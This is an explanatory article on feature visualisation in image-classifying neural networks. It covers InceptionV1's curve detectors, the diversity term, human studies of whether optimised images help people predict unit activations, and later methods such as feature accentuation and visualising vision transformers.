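7. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following their understanding of the procedure, largely reproduce the behaviour of the original units.

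A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each curve detector in 3b to each of the simpler curve detectors in the earlier layer 3a. When two connected units prefer the same angle, the positive weights trace the curve, so a short arc in the right direction at any point along it raises the 3b unit's activation. When they prefer opposite angles, the weights at those points are negative. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the 3b unit's preferred angle.

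In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried out the seventh argument in full. They tested their hand-made curve detectors and the natural ones on artificial curves, and the two responded similarly across a range of radii and angles. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the hand-made weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. A wrong theory of how the units work would be unlikely to pass this test, although many small weights in the real network remain unexplained.

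Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 of layer 3b show clocks, so these examples alone would suggest that it detects clocks. To find which parts of each photograph activated the unit, the team multiplied the activations in layer 3a by the weights leading to it, and found that curves contributed the most. One researcher also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images.

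Strong activations turned out to be almost entirely curves, but they are rare. The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. The team therefore weighted each activation level a by how often it occurs:

average activation = Σ a × p(a)

An activation of 10 that occurs 1% of the time adds 0.1 to this average, while an activation of 1 that occurs 5% of the time adds 0.05. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity. The team attributes the rest to noisy images and to sorting mistakes, since many of the "unrelated" photographs contained faint curves. This is plausible, but 55% is a modest figure for the most carefully studied kind of unit in the network, and the researchers who offered this explanation had also proposed the label.

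Some artificial curves activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, which is strong evidence that these units detect curves. But the detection is not robust, because barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

Olah and colleagues accept that the seven arguments cannot rule out a second kind of input, but can only show that any such input is rare or activates the units weakly. Curve detectors also appear in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and later researchers found them in vision transformers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues still described the evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal.

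Few other labels have been studied as closely as the curve detectors. The team expected to spend a week on the ten or so in layer 3b but spent months. Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

### How labels go wrong

The mistaken label "dog's head" for unit 143 of layer 4a came from a single optimised image. Optimisation normally produces one extreme example, which doesn't show what the unit requires and what merely adds to its activation. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimising several images at once and rewarding differences between them.

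The reward is a *diversity term*. It needs a summary of what each image contains, which comes from the activations of a layer. Write A[x, y, i] for the activation of channel i at position (x, y). The summary is a table of numbers called a Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of channels:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} A[x, y, i] × A[x, y, j]

An entry is large when channels i and j are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term compares the matrices of every two images a and b:

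C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here vec turns a matrix into one long list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. The algorithm maximises C together with the unit's activation, so it raises the activation while making the images less alike.

For example, in a layer with two channels, "eye" and "fur", and two positions, image A has an eye at the first position and fur at the second, each with activation 1. Its matrix, written as a list, is (1, 0, 0, 1). Image B has fur at both positions, which gives (0, 0, 0, 2). The cosine similarity is 2 / (√2 × 2), or about 0.71. If B is instead A with the eye and fur swapped, the two lists are identical and the similarity is 1. The term therefore rewards leaving the eye out but not moving it, because summing over positions discards where things are.

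The diverse images for unit 143 included some without eyes and one with upward-curving edges, so its label changed to fur texture. For unit 97 of the same layer, the diversity term produced four different curvy patterns.

*Feature Visualization* also warns that the diversity term can add things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. An eye in the corner of one fur image changes that image's Gram matrix and so raises C, even if it does not increase unit 143's activation. If an image without eyes activates the unit strongly, the unit does not need eyes. But an eye that appears in only one of the diverse images is very weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes, since the diversity term may have put it there.

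The diversity term can also produce unnatural differences between images. The diverse images for the ball detector in layer 5a do not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Grouping real photographs can split a feature more naturally. For the curve detectors, the diversity term still produced only curves, which is evidence that they have no second preferred input of similar strength.

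A label chosen by a measured score can also be wrong. Network Dissection labels each unit with the best match from a fixed list of concepts, and it labels unit 372 of layer 3b "cat". The unit appears to detect whiskers that point to the left, which would correlate with cats. A detector for whole cats would be surprising in this layer, where receptive fields are at most 91 pixels wide. The whisker label is more plausible, but it is based on inspecting images and has not been through the tests used for the curve detectors.

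Unit 406 of 4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team settled on labelling it a tilted circle in three dimensions and concluded that interpreting a unit can be subjective.

### A picture as a variable name

Olah describes the project's aim as reverse-engineering the network by first understanding its neurons and then the weights that connect them. The team compares an optimised image to a variable name in a computer program, and does not claim that the image captures everything a unit does. Meaningful variable names make unfamiliar code easier to follow. A picture of a dog head helps in the same way, because it is easier to remember than "4b:409" and conveys more.

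An incomplete name for a unit can still be useful, but a wrong one leads readers to misinterpret its weights. For example, a reader who thinks unit 143 detects dog heads will misread every circuit that uses it to detect fur.

Some units have no good name, such as unit 55 of layer 4e, which responds to both cats and cars. Optimisation without a diversity term produces one mixture for this unit, and adding the term produces separate kinds of image. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described these as cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, in the same line of research, listed cat legs and no foxes. Both papers describe the unit as polysemantic, but they differ on its animal inputs.

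The gallery's captions suggest that units responding to a mixture of things become more common in deeper layers. From layer 4d on, some units respond to several unrelated things. Others respond to things that only look alike, such as sombreros and satellite dishes, and a unit like that might be called a "wide round dish" unit. By layer 5b, most of the images are collages that make little sense.

Neurons with several meanings make the weights much harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a picture of either neuron does not show which of these the network uses. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such neurons into separate features after training or to train networks that do not form them.

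## Do the images help people predict what a unit responds to?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged their images by eye. Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it responds to a new photograph, so an experiment can measure whether the images give people a correct idea of the unit. A group in Tübingen ran three such studies between 2020 and 2023, each comparing optimised images with the simplest alternative, the photographs that activate the unit most.

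### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine *reference images* that activate a channel strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it as little as possible on the other. In the middle were two new photographs, the *query images*, one from the top of the channel's activations on ImageNet and one from the bottom. Participants chose the one that seemed to belong with the strong references and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

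The reference images are either photographs or optimised images made with the 2017 recipe. The query images are always photographs, because the researchers wanted to know how well people predict a network's behaviour on ordinary inputs. They included the photographic references only as a baseline, and the result surprised them.

| Experiment | References | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
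| 10 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| 23 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| 23 participants | One strong | 64% | 73% |

In the first experiment, people who saw no references at all scored close to chance, so the optimised images do help. A crude way to read the numbers is to suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy is then

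a = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1

By this measure, the 10 participants knew the answer in 64% of the trials with optimised images and in 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

The second experiment tested both lay people and experts, meaning people who knew feature visualisation or at least convolutional networks. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference. They also checked whether published pictures are unrepresentative because researchers pick the best ones. Participants were slightly more accurate on channels chosen for their clear images than on random channels, but this difference was not significant either.

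Accuracy with optimised images was ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. The direction is clear, because photographs led to higher accuracy in all four ways of presenting the reference images that the second experiment compared.

### Hiding part of a photograph

A participant can pass this test without knowing what causes the unit to respond. If a channel responds to feathers, its top photographs and the strong query image all show birds, so someone who thinks the channel detects beaks will still choose correctly. Choosing between two whole photographs therefore does not test the 2017 claim that optimised images isolate causes.

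Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. In one copy they placed the square where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it lowers it least. Participants then chose the copy that they thought still activates the unit more. A person who knows that the unit responds to feathers should choose the copy with the feathers showing. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

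The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in five groups of 50. One group saw nine optimised images, and another saw nine top-activating photographs. A third saw five photographs and four optimised images, and a fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most. The last group saw no references.

People with no references chose correctly 60% of the time. Optimised images raised this to 67%, and the three other kinds of reference raised it to 66–67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. On the crude measure above, the optimised images raised the share of trials in which people knew the answer from 20% to 34%, and the photographs did about as well.

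The group without references beat chance because the photographs contain hints. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered would be right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. People with references scored about four percentage points higher than either rule would.

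This is good evidence against the claim that optimised images give people a special understanding of causes. It is weaker evidence that the kinds of image are equally useful, because the test leaves little room for differences between them to show. Two of the researchers did every trial and scored only one to six points higher than the Mechanical Turk workers. For most units, accuracy was close to chance or just above it, whatever the references. A fixed square is also imprecise, since it may cover only half of what the unit responds to, or much else besides.

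The researchers repeated the earlier task on Mechanical Turk with some of the original units, and photographs again did better. The move from the laboratory to the internet therefore does not explain why the photographs lost their lead.

### Nine networks

Both studies used a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to the choice between two whole photographs to compare nine networks. Newer networks could be expected to be easier to interpret, because larger networks have more units and so less need for superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

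The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Three were variants of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One had ordinary training, one was trained to resist adversarial examples, and one was trained on 400 million images by the CLIP method, which matches images to their captions. Two were vision transformers, one with CLIP training and one without. The study covered 767 units, and about 30 people judged each one. For every network and type of reference, the researchers kept recruiting until 63 people had passed their quality checks.

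None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people's accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and most of the differences were not significant. People did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer trained on ImageNet than on GoogLeNet. With optimised images, their accuracy was lower than with photographs for every network the researchers tested this way, and it tended to fall as the network's own accuracy on ImageNet rose.

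Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did not test people with optimised images for the two transformers, so the transformer scores come only from photographs. Ordinary optimisation on the feed-forward layers gave incoherent pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues' published method adds large-scale noise to the image as it develops, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel regarded as close to a random search. When they removed the noise, the images became unintelligible again.

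The 2017 recipe needed adapting for the convolutional networks because the best number of steps and the best strength of the diversity term varied between networks, and sometimes between two units of the same layer. The code ran at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient was no longer shrinking much. It then searched for the largest diversity strength at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Poor settings are therefore less likely to explain why the optimised images did worse on newer networks, although a unit can respond strongly to an image that a person can't interpret.

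The optimised images worked much better on the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on the ordinary one, as one would expect if high-frequency patterns are part of the problem, but photographs were still far more helpful. With photographs, people who felt confident were more often right for almost all the networks. This held for two networks at most with optimised images, so the participants could not tell when an image had misled them.

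### Replacing the participants with a formula

The researchers released the responses as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. It contains more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Each response includes the person's choice, confidence and reaction time, and the images they saw. The researchers mainly wanted to help others build automatic measures, because testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units on people would cost around $25,000.

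Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built such a measure. They replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model that scores how similar two images look to people. For a query image q, the strong references E⁺ and the weak references E⁻, they compute

Δ(q) = average similarity of q to E⁺ − average similarity of q to E⁻

With q⁺ as the correct query image and q⁻ as the wrong one, the probability of a correct choice is

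p = σ(α (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. They fitted α, the only free parameter, on 5% of the units in the dataset.

The scores correlate with human accuracy at 0.98 across networks and at 0.80 across single units, where noise in the human data limits the correlation for any measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the scores to predict which untested units would be easiest and hardest, and a new experiment with 236 people confirmed the order.

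They used this measure to compare 835 networks and more than 70 million units. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. The researchers used photographs as the references for these scores because people had done best with them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had used photographs in an earlier automated version for the same reason.

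### What the two-choice task misses

The query images come from the extremes of a unit's activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated their test on two of the ResNets with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, leaving the reference images unchanged. Accuracy with photographs already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile. They also tried optimised images on the ordinary ResNet-50, and accuracy fell close to chance on a harder version of the task. Units mostly activate well below their peak. The curve detectors of InceptionV1, for example, are usually only weakly active. High accuracy on the easy task therefore shows that people can recognise what activates a unit most, but it is little evidence that they can predict the rest of its behaviour.

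The task also tests only single units. Where features are in superposition, a low score may mean only that single units were the wrong thing to test.

Using lay participants seems a smaller problem, since experts did no better in the 2020 experiment. But they counted as experts because they knew the technique, not the unit being tested. Participants in the occlusion study spent four to nine seconds on a trial. A test that short cannot measure what the images contribute to months of work like the OpenAI team's on the curve detectors.

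*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found a more serious flaw in the two-choice task. It replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still work out the answer by elimination, because if the weak references are full of corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice.

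This changes comparisons between networks. In the 2023 data, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was 26 or 27 points above its own baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. GoogLeNet's lead over newer networks may therefore also be partly due to elimination. The automated measure would not correct for this, because it compares query images with the weak references in the same way.

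Elimination may also have favoured photographs over optimised images, because corn is easier to recognise in a photograph. The 2020 results partly fit this. Photographs led by 9 points with one strong reference and no weak ones, and by 19 points with nine of each. The number of strong references also changed, so weak references may not account for the whole increase. But elimination cannot explain the 9-point lead, because participants had no weak references in that condition.

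Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others, in which people either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words. The features were latents of sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of the same size class. The study did not include GoogLeNet, but its result agrees with the earlier findings that newer and more capable networks have not become easier for people to interpret.

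### The case for optimised images

The best defence of optimised images is that the two-choice task rewards resemblance. The photographic references and the correct query image all come from the strongly activating end of the same dataset, so they share backgrounds, objects and style. An optimised image shares these only if they raise the activation. Results from DreamSim, the automated measure, support this defence, because it compares only how images look and has no information about the unit, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows. The human experiment in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) addressed the problem by using as the wrong answer a photograph that the network represented similarly to the target but that did not activate the unit at all.

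Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection. They answered that the purpose of explaining a network is to learn how it behaves on natural inputs, so natural query images are the right test. This is convincing if the aim is to predict activations, but less so if the aim is to find out which part of a photograph matters, since a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. However, the occlusion study tested the second aim directly, and the optimised images only matched the natural ones.

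Another reply is that the three studies all tested the 2017 recipe or close variants of it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a repeat of the occlusion task with 174 participants, using two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It included images made with a newer method called MACO. Both the network and the kind of visualisation affected how often people chose correctly, but one condition showed no visualisation, so this overall effect does not by itself establish that the newer images beat the older ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small blinded study in which four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of generated images for 100 autoencoder latents shared a meaning. A method called EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO. However, this compares generated images with one another, and a rating of clarity is not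 a test of prediction, as the misplaced confidence in the 2023 data shows.

Photographs have so far helped people predict strong activations better than optimised images have, and optimised images have at best matched them in other tests. Much of the later work does not compare the two. Colin and colleagues, for instance, showed every participant an optimised image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, all together. That is a sensible way to help people, but only the occlusion study has directly tested combining the two kinds of image. Its mixed group did no better than the group that saw only photographs.

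## Whether optimised images are processed like photographs

One possible reason photographs helped people more than optimised images is that the network processes the two differently. A unit in a late layer depends on thousands of earlier units, and many combinations of their activations can give it the same high value. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether optimised images and photographs produce these high values in the same way.

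The premise is that a visualisation can explain how a network handles natural images only if the network processes the visualisation and those images along similar paths. Take the unit for "cat" in the last layer of a classifier. Photographs of cats presumably activate it through units for paws, whiskers and fur. An optimised image that raises the cat score through quite different units shows one way to raise the score, but not how the network recognises a cat in a photograph.

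### Comparing the paths layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues used the last layer of InceptionV1 because each unit there corresponds to one ImageNet class, so they knew what it should respond to. They optimised ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes and compared them with ImageNet photographs, excluding any that the network misclassified.

In each layer, the activations for an image form a long list of numbers, with one entry for each channel at each position. To compare two images, the researchers ranked the entries in each list and correlated the ranks. This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the two lists have the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. They computed three averages for each layer:

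- ρ_same, for two photographs of the same class
- ρ_diff, for two photographs of different classes
- ρ_vis, for a photograph and an optimised image of the same class

They then rescaled the last of these so that the two kinds of photograph pair mark the ends of the scale:

score = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3, and a cat photograph and an optimised cat image at 0.35. The score is (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that the optimised image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

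The researchers counted 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations per image. At three comparisons a second, comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a mismatch in the early layers, since an optimised image of a cat can have odd colours and edges and still show a cat. But the mismatch continued into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce activations similar to those from a photograph of one. The rise at the end is weak evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image in the same way, because the optimisation aims to activate the class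 unit, and the layers just before that unit largely determine its value.

To test whether optimised images are processed differently from photographs simply because they are unlike the training data, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed both ends of the scale with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard models lose 10–15% in accuracy, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were still much more alike inside the network than photographs and optimised images were, except in the last few layers. An ordinary difference between photograph collections therefore can't explain the result, but a larger difference of the same kind still could, since an optimised image is much further from an ImageNet photograph than a NINCO photograph is.

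The score also has a weakness that the extra datasets do not address: it compares activations position by position, so a snout in the top left and one in the bottom right activate different entries. Photographs tend to have similar layouts, with one object near the middle, whereas an optimised image often repeats a motif across the frame. The score may therefore be low partly because of where things are in the image. The optimised images also leave out the backgrounds that photographs of a class share, an omission the 2017 researchers regarded as an advantage.

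A high score would not prove much either. Top-activating photographs pass simply because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurements support this for the class units of one network, but they did not test hidden units such as the curve detectors, which have far fewer layers before them.

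### What the maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical argument does not depend on InceptionV1. They write f(x) for a unit's activation on an image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualisation works perfectly and returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. They count this as understanding the unit only if it lets someone predict f(x) for a new image. They consider exact predictions, predictions within some margin, and predictions only of whether f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min.

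Guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image gives an error of at most half the range of f. Geirhos and colleagues prove that if f can be any neural network, no method of predicting f from the two images that maximise and minimise it can guarantee a smaller error.

Two very simple functions show why. Let x be a single number, such as the share of an image that is covered in fur, and let

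f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

| Share of fur, x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at x = 0 (no fur) and their maximum at x = 1 (all fur), so a researcher could get the same two images for each. The units differ everywhere in between. When fur covers half the image, f₁ is inactive and f₂ is at its peak. Someone who has only the two images must make the same prediction for both units, and at half coverage the safest guess, 0.5, is wrong by half the range for each. The flat stretches mean that other images tie with these two; for example, f₂ is also at its peak at x = 0.6. Tilting the flat stretches slightly removes the ties and still leaves a gap of almost 1 between the units at half coverage.

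Both functions are tiny neural networks. f₁ is a single neuron of the kind in GoogLeNet, with a weight of 2 and a constant of −1, and f₂ is 1 minus the output of another such neuron. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help, because each function is the best possible fit to some dataset. For example, f₁ is the best fit to a dataset that labels x "yes" with probability f₁(x).

Stronger assumptions about f help only when they are very strong.

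| What is known about f | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It consists of linear pieces, or only ever rises | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | The error can still reach a quarter of the range |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | A better prediction only if L is small |
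| It is linear, with several inputs | Nothing better than the midpoint in some cases |
| It is linear, with one input | Exact prediction |
| It is constant | Exact prediction |

If L = 1, a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 must be the straight line f(x) = x, so the extremes determine the whole function. With L = 2, f₁ and f₂ are both possible again.

Feature visualisation can be ambiguous even for linear functions of two pixels. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 when the first pixel is dark and the second bright, and both 1 when the first is bright and the second dark. But when both pixels are bright, x₁ is 1 and 1 − x₂ is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could remove this ambiguity. If the norm of the image is fixed, as in the 2009 work of Erhan and colleagues, the best image for a linear unit is a picture of its weights, which shows which pixel matters.

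Deep networks meet none of the helpful conditions. InceptionV1 takes 150,528 input values (224 × 224 × 3), and its units are not linear in them. Adversarial examples show that tiny changes to the input can change its outputs greatly, so L is not small. Training a network to resist such examples is associated with a smaller L, which fits the higher scores that Zimmermann and colleagues found for optimised images on the robust ResNet-50.

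The theorems show that for nearly every unit a person predicts correctly, another possible unit has the same extremes and behaves differently. They don't show that training produces both. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does, and say that people's better-than-chance predictions in the earlier experiments are compatible with the theory. The theorems also assume that a person has only the extremes. A researcher with access to the network can tell f₁ from f₂ by running it on one photograph that is half fur. Top-activating photographs alone would not be enough, because they also show only the unit's strongest responses. Geirhos and colleagues expect their proofs to extend to such photographs.

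According to the theory, units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using human scores from the earlier studies. They started the optimisation from photographs that strongly activate each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36), but the relationship was weaker over the full 512 steps. They found no relationship between ease of interpretation and how far the whole path strayed from a straight line. The researchers call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right because the result depends on which steps they count.

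### Which uses survive

Critics and users of the method disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. *Feature Visualization* made broad claims in 2017, including that the method answers questions about what a network is looking for, but it also warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. Later work on InceptionV1 claims less for the images. *Visualizing Weights* uses them only as variable names for neurons, and *Curve Detectors* supports its labels with evidence from artificial curves and sorted photographs.

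This reply works for the curve detectors, where seven separate arguments support the label, but less well for the many units that the OpenAI team examined for only a few minutes. A label describes how a unit responds to photographs, so it may be wrong if the optimised image activates the unit by an unusual path. Researchers can find such a mistake by checking the weights or photographs from across the unit's whole range of activations.

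On a poster about the same work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. This seems reasonable. An optimised image activates its unit, whatever path its signal takes through the network, so it can suggest an explanation that no photograph in the dataset would. But it cannot show how the network classifies a photograph or how strongly a unit will respond to a new one.

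Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its accuracy on ImageNet stays almost unchanged. Regulators and other outside auditors therefore cannot rely on visualisations of a network they receive from its developer. Adding top-activating photographs does not solve the problem, because other researchers have shown that a developer can manipulate those too. The risk is much smaller for researchers who trained the network themselves.

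### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* offers a direct answer to the path test. The method starts the optimisation from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖

where τ is a random crop with added noise, a gives the activations of an early layer, and λ sets how closely the image must follow the photograph inside the network. Each step applies the same τ to both images and averages over 16 random versions. Measuring the distance in pixels instead gave faint patterns all over the image, and measuring it in a late layer allowed hallucinated objects.

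When the researchers repeated the path test with Pearson correlation, ordinary visualisations again did badly, but the accentuated images correlated more highly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other. This is plausible because an image that exaggerates what a class has in common should be closer to most of its members than two random members are to each other.

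The method succeeds partly because it begins with a photograph and penalises departures from the photograph's activations, but λ alone does not explain the success. A large λ gave excellent scores in early layers and worse ones in later layers, while λ = 0 produced something close to an ordinary visualisation. The best scores came from a moderate λ.

An accentuated image can mislead viewers even when the network processes it along a natural path. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus features appeared, although the iguana had strongly inhibited that class. They therefore mask the result with a map of the regions that affected the unit in the original photograph. In their small experiment, people predicted activations correctly 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The researchers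 report a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the lead over photographs is not convincing.

They also acknowledge that realism can conflict with discovery. An image may have to depart from the photograph to reveal that a network relies on something it should ignore, and the penalty discourages this. For example, an accentuated photograph of a dumbbell on a rack might never show the muscular arm that appeared in Google's 2015 images.

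## The 2022 study of features in 38 vision transformers

Most of the evidence on whether optimised images help people, and on whether networks process them like photographs, comes from convolutional networks. For vision transformers, researchers first had to find out whether the method gives readable images. Ghiasi and colleagues tested this in December 2022 by running the same procedure on 38 models.

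Ghiasi and colleagues take most of their examples from ViT-B/16 and from ViT-B/32, which divides the image into fewer, larger patches. The other models include DeiT, a version of ViT that needs less training data; ConViT, which builds in some of the locality of a convolution; and Swin, which computes attention only within small windows. Two models were trained with CLIP. The researchers judged all the images by eye, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had done in 2017.

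### Images of whole classes

Part of the procedure came from *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), which took on the easier task of finding images that make a classifier choose a given class. The penalties that keep such images from turning into noise need tuning for each network, because a setting that suits one can produce blur or speckle on another. Some methods also rely on averages stored in batch normalisation layers, which vision transformers do not have.

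*Plug-In Inversion* uses no penalty. The algorithm first optimises a small, low-resolution image for 400 steps. It then enlarges the result, surrounds it with a border of random noise and repeats the optimisation, for seven stages in all. The object therefore takes shape in the middle of the frame, and later stages add detail. At every step, the image must keep its class score when the code shifts it or changes its colours.

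The colour change, ColorShift, was new. For each of the three colour channels, it draws a factor σ between 0.37 and 2.72 and a constant μ between −1 and 1, and replaces every pixel value x with σx − μ. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that this forces the optimiser to find meaningful shapes, because an image that depends on one shade scores poorly under most of the changes. They tried it on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Without ColorShift, a weak smoothness penalty gave noise and a strong one gave blur. With it, the penalty's strength hardly mattered, and the method worked even without one.

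The study tested its method by making one image for each ImageNet class from ViT-B/32 and having a range of other networks classify the images. These networks named the intended class for 77.0% of the images, compared with 35.2% for images made with DeepDream's penalties. This is fair evidence that the images show their classes, since a pattern that exploits the quirks of one network would probably fool the others less often. The method had no advantage on ResMLP, a network built only from feed-forward layers, where it scored 49.2% and DeepDream scored 51.3%.

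### The procedure for hidden features

The 2022 study of hidden features kept the shifts and ColorShift, dropped the staged enlargement, and brought back a smoothness penalty. Write A[p, i] for entry i of the vector that represents patch p in some layer. As with a channel in GoogLeNet, the quantity to raise is the sum over the whole map:

f(x) = Σ_p A[p, i]

At each step, the algorithm makes eight randomly altered copies of the image, a₁(x) to a₈(x), and moves towards

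x* = argmax Σₖ [ f(aₖ(x)) − λ TV(aₖ(x)) ]

TV is total variation and λ is 0.00005. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the TV term as a penalty, but they print a plus sign in front of λ, which would reward noise because the formula is to be maximised.

To make each copy, the code shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, applies ColorShift and then adds independent random noise to every pixel. The study calls the last step Gaussian smoothing. The noise makes each image rougher, but averaging over many noisy copies smooths f, the function that the algorithm maximises, by removing narrow peaks and keeping broad ones.

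A function of a single pixel x shows how much difference this makes:

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(10x)

The first term is a broad wave and the second a fine ripple. The broad wave's slope never exceeds 1, but the ripple's reaches 10, so the ripple determines the direction of most steps and the search stops on the nearest small crest. Averaging over noise with standard deviation s multiplies a wave sin(kx) by exp(−k²s²/2). With s = 0.5, this factor is 0.88 for the broad wave and about 0.000004 for the ripple. Eight copies are too few to cancel the ripple within one step, but its contribution changes sign at random from step to step, so it mostly cancels over many steps while the broad wave's contribution accumulates.

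The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 and falls steadily to zero, so the algorithm first finds a broad peak and then refines the image on the true function. The optimiser is Adam, with a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to zero over 400 steps. One image takes at most 90 seconds on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

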